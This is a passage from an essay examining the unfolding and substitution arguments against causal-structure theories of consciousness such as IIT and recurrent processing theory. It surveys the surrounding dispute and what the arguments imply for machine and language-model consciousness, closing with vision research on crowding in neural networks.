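Usher and colleagues follow him and describe a test they consider free of circularity, since a researcher doesn't have to assume RPT or IIT to interpret the result. She uses magnetic pulses to disrupt feedback to a particular visual area, in volunteers or in herself, and checks whether the experience changes. If the experience disappears whenever the feedback does, this supports the claim that human consciousness needs recurrent processing.

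They are right that this isn't circular. However, a pulse that disrupts the loops also disrupts whatever the loops were doing. A supporter of GWT would therefore expect experience to change too, and so would Herzog, who accepts that human brains need their loops. To separate the theories, researchers would have to remove the loops but keep their function, as with the hearing implant, and then the patient's reports would stay the same by design. Usher and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that it matters only for a theory of consciousness in general, and that for now researchers should test theories on humans.

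This answer assumes that we should trust a person's reports only if we have no reason to suspect a lie, the link between her experience and her speech or movement is intact, and she resembles us in relevant ways, including the structure of her brain. An unfolded robot fails the last condition. The cerebellum offers some evidence that this structural difference is relevant. It has more neurons than the cortex but is largely feedforward, and it appears to contribute nothing to experience. But the cerebellum has different functions from the cortex, so a functionalist can also explain its apparent lack of contribution.

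Albantakis mentions a prediction more specific to IIT, that changing the connections within the conscious part of the brain should change the experience even if the activity stays the same. But the person could report the change only if activity differed somewhere on the way to her mouth or hand, and a functionalist could attribute the new experience to that difference.

Testing theories on humans first is sensible, but experiments on ordinary humans don't test the claims that make IIT and RPT causal-structure theories. For RPT, they can test whether humans need recurrent processing to be conscious, and many functionalists would agree that they do. They don't test RPT's further claim that recurrent processing would be necessary even if something else did the same job.

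### Blockhead and the case against functionalism

Usher and colleagues also argue that the reasoning proves too much. They use the philosopher Ned Block's thought experiment about Blockhead, a robot that behaves exactly like a person but does no thinking, because it looks up each response in an enormous table. In an experiment with 300 trials and two possible stimuli on each, a table covering every possible history would need 2³⁰⁰ entries for the last answer alone. That is about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Such a table is impractical, but the unfolding argument doesn't require its substitute to be practical either.

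A functionalist normally says that Blockhead lacks a mind because it runs the wrong algorithm. But there are always many algorithms for the same input-output function. For example, one can add any number *n* to the input, subtract it again and then proceed as before. Usher and colleagues reason that if behaviour can't reveal which wiring matters for consciousness, it can't reveal which algorithm matters either. Functionalist theories would then be as unscientific as IIT, and only behaviourism would be left.

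Kleiner had made this point about GWT, and Herzog and his coauthors answered him in 2022. If the workspace is defined functionally, they wrote, then the lookup table has one too, and there is no theorem that the same input-output function is possible both with and without a workspace. But a table has no competing processes and broadcasts nothing, so if it has a global workspace, the term seems to mean little more than "behaves like a system with a global workspace". Albantakis asks what behaviour could show that a lookup table has one, and nobody has proposed a criterion.

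Usher and colleagues overreach when they extend the problem to cognitive science as a whole. Under P4, a psychologist studying how people sort a list or search their memory can still use brain data to find out which algorithm the brain runs. P4 only rules out assuming that this algorithm is the conscious one. The objection is therefore strong against functionalist theories of consciousness but weak against functionalist explanations of memory or attention.

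### The substitution argument

Kleiner and Hoel (2021), in *Falsification and consciousness*, turn the unfolding argument into a general result about testing. Any test of a theory of consciousness compares two things. The theory predicts an experience from data about the inside of the system, such as a brain scan. The experimenter infers an experience from other data, usually a report. Let *o* be all the data from a trial, pred(*o*) the set of experiences compatible with the theory's prediction, and inf(*o*) the experience that the experimenter infers. There is a mismatch if

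inf(*o*) ∉ pred(*o*),

which means that the inferred experience is not among the predicted ones.

A substitute system could give the same report but differ so much inside that the predictions for the two systems have no experience in common. The experimenter would infer the same experience *e* in both cases. Since *e* can't belong to both predicted sets, the inference doesn't match the prediction for at least one of the systems. For RPT, the first system could be a person who says she saw the arrow, and the second an unfolded network that gives the same report. For GWT, the second could be Blockhead.

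Kleiner and Hoel call the two kinds of data independent if the internal data can vary while the report stays fixed. They prove that if the data are independent and the theory makes at least two incompatible predictions, a substitution exists for every possible report. In that case, either every inference from reports is wrong or the theory is false before anyone runs an experiment.

A theory can avoid the substitution problem by tying its prediction to the report, for instance by saying that being conscious of something is the same as being disposed to report it, but then no experiment can falsify the theory, because the prediction and the inference always match. Kleiner and Hoel think this may apply to GWT. A version of GWT that requires long-range connections in the cortex is open to substitution, while one that counts anything with the right behaviour as a workspace is untestable.

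On this account, Doerig and colleagues were wrong to single out causal-structure theories. But the proof assumes that the same report justifies the same inference, whatever system gives it, and IIT's defenders reject that assumption. If an experimenter trusts people's reports but not those of lookup tables, her inference already depends partly on what is inside the system. But it doesn't have to depend on φ, so the theory could still be wrong. One result covers data that vary independently and the other covers data that are strictly tied together, while research on human beings plausibly falls somewhere in between.

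Ganesh (2021), in *No Substitute for Functionalism*, raises a different objection, that changing a system's internal structure doesn't always change a theory's prediction. Suppose a theory's predictions depend only on the system's abstract functional states and the transitions between them. Two recurrent networks with different numbers of hidden units can go through the same functional states, in which case the theory makes the same prediction for both. Ganesh proves that no substitutions exist for theories of this type.

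How much this helps depends on what counts as a functional state. For example, the XOR unit from the previous section only needs to remember whether it has received an odd or an even number of 1s, but another machine could store the whole sequence and give the same answers. If the two machines count as functionally different under the theory, substitution is possible again. If all states that lead to the same future behaviour are merged, both machines reduce to the same two states. The input-output function alone then determines the theory's prediction, which avoids substitution by bringing the theory close to behaviourism.

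### A tollbooth with and without feedback

Hanson and Walker (2020), in *Formalizing Falsification for Theories of Consciousness Across Computational Hierarchies*, illustrate the problem with a device one could build on a table, a tollbooth that lifts its barrier after eight quarters. It needs eight internal states, which three bits can store, and the designer can choose which combination of bits represents each state.

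With ordinary binary counting (000, 001, 010, 011 and so on), the last bit flips with every coin, the middle bit flips when the last is 1, and the first bit flips when both of the others are 1. Influence between bits goes only from right to left. If the designer instead uses the order 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, the next value of the last bit depends on the other two bits, and their next values depend on it, so the circuit has feedback. Both tollbooths count to eight with three bits and lift the barrier at the same moment. Hanson and Walker build one circuit with φ above zero in every state and another with a φ of zero.

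Hanson and Walker distinguish between the abstract pattern of states, the binary labels that encode it, and the logic gates that carry it out. IIT calculates φ from the labels, but in the laboratory its supporters infer consciousness from evidence such as sleep and reports, which doesn't depend on any particular labelling. By that standard, IIT is already false, because it makes different predictions for the two tollbooths. If its supporters infer consciousness from the labels instead, IIT becomes unfalsifiable. To avoid both results, they propose that a theory must make the same prediction for any two systems that differ only in details the experimenter doesn't use to infer consciousness.

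This criterion is a good test of consistency, but it doesn't settle which details an experimenter should ignore. Hanson and Walker leave that open, and even allow that energy efficiency might be relevant. IIT's defenders can therefore accept the criterion and say that reports are valid evidence only when they come from systems built like us. But they can't rely on reports that favour IIT and dismiss those that don't.

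### The pseudoscience dispute

In September 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter that called IIT pseudoscience. They explained their reasons in a 2025 commentary in *Nature Neuroscience*, *What makes a theory of consciousness unscientific?*, whose contributing authors include Herzog, Doerig, Schurger, Hanson and Michel. In it, Klincewicz, Cheng and colleagues argue that IIT's core claims are untestable even in principle, because finding a brain's φ would require considering every component at every scale of space and time, which is impossible. IIT also attributes consciousness to simple grids of logic gates even when all of them are inactive. Since this consciousness would have no observable consequences, they compare it to a soul. They consider IIT-inspired measures of brain complexity good science, but argue that these don't test the theory's core.

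The objection that φ can't be calculated is weaker than the unfolding argument. Scientists often use approximations to test theories whose equations they can't solve exactly, but IIT so far has only proxies for φ, not approximations. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues, who are sympathetic to much of IIT, add in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that φ isn't even well defined for real physical systems. Better mathematics might change this. The unfolding argument would apply even if φ could be measured perfectly, because subjects' reports would still not show whether φ measured consciousness.

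In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied that the accusation exposes a crisis in the dominant view, which explains consciousness by computation and function. IIT instead starts from consciousness and, they say, accounts for it in objective, testable terms. According to The New York Times (2025), they also wrote that the 2023 letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) critically assessed the charge and looked for lessons the field could learn from it.

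Erik Hoel, a former student of Tononi's and co-author of the substitution argument, was among IIT's defenders. In *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"*, he worried that the letter could help bring about a "consciousness winter", in which the topic loses scientific respectability. His defense of IIT is consistent with the substitution argument, because if substitution threatens nearly all theories, it isn't a reason to call one of them pseudoscience. Hoel told Scientific American, for *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*, that the complaint about meaningful tests applies to other theories too.

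IIT's supporters can also point to a large experiment that tested both IIT and GWT. The Cogitate Consortium, which included supporters of both theories, published the results in Nature in 2025. The researchers recorded brain activity in 256 people while they looked at pictures for varying lengths of time. Supporters of IIT had predicted that researchers could best decode what people saw from the back of the cortex, that activity there would last as long as the picture, and that areas there would stay synchronised. The first two predictions did well and the third failed. GWT also had problems, including the general absence of a predicted burst of activity when the picture disappeared. Liad Mudrik, who co-led the project, told Scientific American that the researchers had tested IIT and falsified one of its predictions.

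That is a fair answer to the claim that IIT has no testable consequences, but it doesn't answer Herzog's argument. The predictions concern where and when activity occurs in human brains, and nobody derived them by calculating φ for a cortex. Someone who thinks consciousness depends on a function that the back of the brain carries out could also make the first two predictions. The participants also saw every picture clearly, so the experiment lacked the unconscious alternative that Herzog and his coauthors require.

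Albantakis thinks IIT's best evidence will come from explaining what experiences are like. Her chapter defends toy models, which are networks small enough to analyse completely. One is meant to explain why visual space feels extended. In a grid where each unit connects to its neighbours, a connected patch of units counts as a whole because it can't be divided without cutting links, while two separate patches don't. The connected patches overlap and contain one another just as regions of the visual field do. Barrett and colleagues consider this a notable achievement that no other major theory has matched, and it is more specific than the general claim that consciousness needs integration. But an unfolded network would produce the same reports about space, so the match supports IIT only for someone who already trusts human reports more than the network's.

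Barrett and colleagues distinguish this strong form of IIT, which identifies experience with the theory's mathematical quantities everywhere, from a weak form, in which researchers look for measures that track consciousness in particular experiments. The perturbational complexity index supports both equally well. The unfolding argument does not apply to weak IIT, which makes no claim about unfolded networks, but functionalists could accept weak IIT too.

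## What the arguments imply for machine consciousness

Researchers have proposed dozens of theories of consciousness, and experiments have eliminated very few of them. In *Hard criteria*, Doerig and colleagues suspect that the field lacks agreed standards, and they propose four. A theory should:

1. explain cases in which people are sometimes conscious of a stimulus and sometimes not, as in masking;
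2. answer the unfolding argument;
3. say whether very small networks are conscious and, if they are, how many consciousnesses a large network contains;
4. say which systems other than awake humans are conscious.

The last two matter most for machines.

### Large networks and other systems

The large network argument applies to theories that accept that tiny networks are conscious. If fewer than ten neurons are enough for consciousness, a human brain may contain billions of conscious groups of neurons. Proponents of such a theory then need a rule for which group is the person, or they must give up the idea that a person has a single consciousness. Doerig and colleagues think this is a problem for global workspace theory (GWT) too, because two neurons connected to a small recurrent hub have the structure of a workspace. The immune system also broadcasts signals widely, but it is not conscious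 under GWT.

IIT identifies the conscious system as the one with the highest φ. Doerig and colleagues object that gravity connects the objects in a galaxy, so a galaxy has some φ too. They add that a whole always has at least as much φ as its parts, so perhaps only the universe is conscious. This second claim is wrong, because two recurrent groups with only a one-way link have a joint φ of zero. IIT can therefore allow a conscious brain inside an unconscious universe. Their more convincing objection is that several other measures fit IIT's axioms as well as φ does but give very different results, so the choice of φ is partly arbitrary.

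The other-systems argument affects theories that describe consciousness in terms of human biology. Rodolfo Llinás and colleagues, for example, link it to synchronised activity in loops between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain. Damage to one part of the thalamus leads to coma, so people evidently need it to be conscious. But we can't infer from this whether an animal or a computer without a thalamus could be conscious. To answer that, the theory would have to specify what the thalamus does that matters for consciousness. Doerig and colleagues compare this to explaining Microsoft Word by describing how it runs on Windows. Even a complete description wouldn't explain what Word is or which other computers could run it.

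They also show the brain scan of a man with drastically reduced brain volume who, they write, lives normally and has no cognitive problems. The claim about cognitive problems is too strong, since the original case report in the *Lancet* reported his IQ as 75. But the example depends only on his being conscious, which he plainly was.

A theory that avoids one of these two arguments tends to be vulnerable to the other. According to higher-order theories, a mental state is conscious if the person also represents herself as being in that state. If any two-stage computation counts as such a representation, a trivial computer program is conscious. If only human thinking counts, the theory can't be applied to anything else until someone explains what makes a process a thought.

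Michel and Lau, in *Higher-order theories do just fine*, reply that their version avoids both problems. On their view, consciousness requires a mechanism that distinguishes sensory activity caused by the world from activity the brain generates itself, and meaningful signals from noise. The mechanism must also pass its results to a general system for forming beliefs and making decisions. A handful of neurons can't do this, but a machine could in principle. They wrote in 2020 that no AI system had met these requirements. A lack of general reasoning is now a much less convincing objection, so the case against current systems would have to rest more on whether they have the mechanism for distinguishing signals.

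Doerig and colleagues find at least one challenge for each of the 13 theories they review. Their verdicts on the four best-known theories are as follows.

| Theory | Conscious and unconscious cases | Unfolding argument | Small and large networks | Other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IIT | Addresses them | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Makes precise predictions |
| RPT | Addresses them | Vulnerable | Vulnerable | Makes predictions |
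| GWT | Addresses them | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable | Makes predictions |
| Higher-order theory | Addresses them | Not vulnerable | Vulnerable if any two-stage computation counts | Vulnerable if only human-like thought counts |

They present these verdicts as their own interpretation and don't think a theory should be discarded for failing a criterion. The verdict on GWT and unfolding is the most doubtful, because a network can have the same input-output function as a workspace without containing one.

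### Are the criteria neutral?

The criteria drew many published commentaries. According to *Comparing theories of consciousness*, commentators generally agreed that there are too many theories but disputed the criteria, which some thought favoured functionalism. *The hard problem makes the easy problems hard* (2021) rejects the plan to set philosophy aside and simply collect data. It argues that nobody can collect data on consciousness without already taking a position, openly or not, on the philosophical question.

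Doerig and colleagues had anticipated part of this. They wrote that the criteria are tied to behaviour because they concern data, and that a theory can include any metaphysical assumption, but its proponents need data if they claim empirical support for it. Herzog and colleagues took the same position in their 2022 reply to critics of the unfolding argument.

This answers the charge for the first criterion, which most theories can accept. It works less well for the second, which assumes that two systems with the same reports provide the same evidence. Supporters of IIT reject that assumption, so the criterion isn't neutral between IIT and its rivals. The disagreement has few practical consequences for people, because everyone agrees that awake people are conscious, but for a machine the assumption determines whether its reports count as evidence at all.

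### No loops, no verdict

If the unfolding argument is sound, the absence of loops can't by itself show that a machine is unconscious. In the unfolding paper, Doerig, Herzog and their colleagues drew this conclusion about imaginary "feedforward brains" that pass the Turing test, respond like humans in masking and rivalry experiments, and describe what it is like to see red. They argue that a theory can't be tested if it implies that these brains are unconscious because of their wiring.

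The arguments don't imply that any actual machine is conscious. Unfolding a network preserves only its input-output behavior. A feedforward chess program has recurrent equivalents, and perhaps none of them is conscious. To conclude that a machine is conscious, one has to know which functions matter for consciousness, and the unfolding argument doesn't identify them.

Herzog and his coauthors don't claim to know whether machines can be conscious. The end of *Hard criteria* compares consciousness research to the study of magnetism in antiquity. People knew that certain stones attracted others, but couldn't explain why until physicists understood electricity much later. Herzog and his coauthors suggest that consciousness may likewise be part of the solution to a computational problem that nobody has discovered yet. If they are right, a machine could satisfy every current functionalist theory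 and still lack the relevant function, or have it without anyone noticing.

Albantakis, who defends IIT, agrees that researchers need a general theory to judge whether AI is conscious. They can extrapolate from humans to animals because the two share ancestry and have similar abilities. Machines don't share that ancestry, and a list of the brain processes that accompany human consciousness doesn't show which of them a machine would need. But she holds that theories can be validated only in healthy adult humans who can report their experiences. Applying a validated theory to a computer then requires a further assumption about which features of those humans made the theory true. Functionalists and supporters of IIT disagree about that assumption, and tests on humans are consistent with both views.

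### A robot run by a simulated brain

In 2022, Herzog, Schurger and Doerig gave a second version of their argument that doesn't need an unfolded network. As Usher and colleagues describe it, a computer simulation of a real person's brain controls a robot. Such simulations usually run on serial computers, which carry out steps one at a time. The robot would still give the same results as the person on every test of consciousness, so, according to the argument, there would be no reason to call one conscious and the other not.

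This version suits functionalists better because a detailed simulation, unlike Blockhead's lookup table, also reproduces the intermediate steps. If the brain has a workspace in which contents compete, the simulation has one in software. A supporter of global workspace theory can therefore call the robot conscious and the table unconscious, though that distinction still rests on more than behaviour.

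Usher and colleagues point out that Ned Block used a very similar case to attack functionalism. Block imagined the population of China simulating a brain, with each person acting as a neuron and passing on signals by telephone. The system controls a body and behaves like a person, though slowly. Many people find it hard to believe that this system tastes chocolate ice cream. Usher and colleagues grant that Block's argument isn't conclusive, but they would be surprised if an argument for the opposite conclusion were conclusive.

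The two arguments are less opposed than they seem. Block relies on an intuition that the system has no experience. Herzog and his coauthors argue that no experiment could confirm such an intuition, which could be true even if the intuition were correct. Their argument also assumes that a scientific theory must not go beyond what such experiments can show, which their critics deny.

Under IIT, the robot's hardware determines whether it is conscious, not its program. φ depends on how physical components affect one another, and loading a different program doesn't change a computer's wiring. *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (2024), by a group that includes Albantakis, Koch and Tononi, compares a simple network of on-off units with a basic computer that simulates it exactly. The two systems are functionally equivalent, but under IIT they don't have the same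 experience, whatever the simulated network does. The group concludes that a conventional computer could reproduce a person's behaviour, perhaps even by simulating her neurons, without reproducing her experience.

Under IIT, whether an AI is conscious depends on its hardware, so the theory doesn't rule out conscious AI. An appendix to the unfolding paper illustrates this with an echo state network, in which inputs drive a fixed pool of recurrent units and training adjusts only the connections that read the answer out of the pool. If the pool is large enough and its activity varied enough, the network can learn any function. Doerig and colleagues note that the pool could in principle be a device with arbitrarily high φ. One could then build two equivalent chatbots, one using such a device and the other running on an ordinary computer. According to IIT, the first would be highly conscious and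 the second would not, yet both would give the same answer if asked whether they were conscious.

Michel and Lau doubt that hardware can be chosen so freely in practice. A machine that behaves like a person has to do so in real time, and some materials can't carry out some functions at all (their example is Swiss cheese). They think an efficient implementation of their monitoring mechanism might need hardware so similar to a nervous system that it would essentially be biological. A functionalist can accept this engineering claim, but if true, it would make conscious machines much rarer than the simulation argument suggests.

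### Language models

The unfolding paper and *Hard criteria* concern robots and imaginary brains. Others have applied the same reasoning to language models, though it isn't obvious whether these models have loops.

A standard language model passes a text through a fixed stack of layers and assigns a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Within that step, no signal returns to an earlier layer. The system then picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Its output therefore affects the same units later, so the model together with its text is a recurrent network. The text carries information from earlier steps to later ones, as the stored output did in the XOR unit. The loop is narrow, however, because with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each step adds at most log₂(100,000) ≈ 17 bits. Models usually also store intermediate results to save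 time, but they could recompute these from the text.

Recurrent processing theory (RPT) doesn't clearly apply to the loop in which a language model's output becomes part of its next input. Lamme was interested in loops between stages in the analysis of a single stimulus, while a language model's loop begins only after a full pass through the layers. If physical loops are what count, the computer running the model has plenty, since a common type of memory cell consists of two logic gates that feed each other. So the claim that a language model lacks recurrence is about its program, but RPT in its causal-structure form is about physical connections.

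One can also read recurrence as a feature of the algorithm. Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues did this in their 2023 report *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence*, which used several theories to list properties to look for in AI systems. The property for RPT was "algorithmic recurrence", which roughly means that the system applies the same operation repeatedly. On this reading, the chain of three XOR gates is recurrent although no signal returns to an earlier gate. RPT then survives step-by-step unfolding, but only because it has become a functionalist theory. It also then shares GWT's difficulty, because other feedforward networks give the same outputs without repeating any operation.

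Erik Hoel's *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) extends the substitution argument to language models. A deployed language model doesn't change its connection strengths while generating text, so a simpler fixed system, such as a lookup table, could in principle have the same input-output function. Hoel argues that no falsifiable and non-trivial theory could count such a substitute as conscious. He also argues that language models are so close to these substitutes that no such theory could count them as conscious either. People, by contrast, keep learning, and he thinks a theory based on continual learning could be both falsifiable and non-trivial.

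Two steps in Hoel's argument are doubtful. The first is his contrast between language models and people. Over a limited period, a table like Blockhead's, which lists a response to every possible history, could also match a system that learns. Hoel therefore needs to explain why such a table isn't a fair substitute for a person if a table of whole texts is a fair substitute for a language model. The second is the inference that a system isn't conscious because no testable theory classifies it as conscious. This inference holds only if the truth about consciousness must be testable. Herzog and his coauthors need only the weaker premise that science should not adopt untestable theories. That premise implies that it's unscientific to confidently deny machine consciousness on the basis of wiring, but it doesn't justify confidently asserting it on the basis of the machine's reports.

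### What crowding shows about real networks

All of these arguments require two systems with exactly the same input-output function. No existing machine has the same input-output function as a person, and vision research, Herzog's own field, illustrates how large the difference can be.

People find it harder to identify an object in peripheral vision when other objects surround it, an effect called crowding. Herzog's group shows observers a vernier in peripheral vision and asks which way the lower bar is shifted. The task becomes much harder if a square surrounds the vernier. Observers do much better again when the researchers add three squares on each side to form a row of seven, although one would expect more squares to make the task even harder. Herzog and colleagues explain this "uncrowding" as they explained their earlier result with 25 verniers, by proposing that the squares group with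 one another and leave the vernier as a separate object.

In *Crowding reveals fundamental differences in local vs. global processing in humans and machines* (2020), Doerig, Bornet and colleagues tested feedforward convolutional networks, which recognise photographs very well. These networks detect small features and combine them over larger and larger areas. They did not show the human pattern of crowding, and the researchers attributed this to the networks' architecture and not just their training.

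A second paper from 2020, *Capsule networks as recurrent models of grouping and segmentation*, reports a network that did show uncrowding. A capsule network revises, over several rounds, which parts belong to which object. Ordinary recurrent convolutional networks failed the same test, so loops weren't enough unless they carried out grouping. This fits Herzog's general view that loops matter for what they accomplish. In *Dynamics of vision*, which EPFL lists among Herzog's publications for 2025, Morea and colleagues found that grouping takes longer than crowding. This also fits his view, since grouping would take longer if it needed additional rounds of processing.

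Herzog's laboratory argues both that feedforward networks can do anything recurrent ones can and that feedforward networks fail at crowding. These claims are compatible because the 1989 theorem guarantees that a matching feedforward network exists, but not that a particular architecture of practical size will learn the function from photographs. For example, if a capsule network always runs three rounds of grouping, writing them out as three successive stages gives a feedforward network that shows uncrowding.

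Behaviour therefore still provides evidence about consciousness in real machines, because the third premise of the unfolding argument covers only systems with the same input-output function. A person and a convolutional network have different ones, as their different responses to a row of squares show. It is harder to determine which differences matter. Failing to show uncrowding doesn't prove that a network is unconscious, just as it wouldn't prove that a person is. Lonnqvist, Bornet, Doerig and Herzog raised the same problem for models of vision in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision* (2021). They argued that researchers often don't know which human functions a network ought to reproduce, and that it is unclear, for example, whether a good model should be subject to visual illusions. They recommended comparing networks with humans as biologists compare species, focusing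 on differences rather than similarities.
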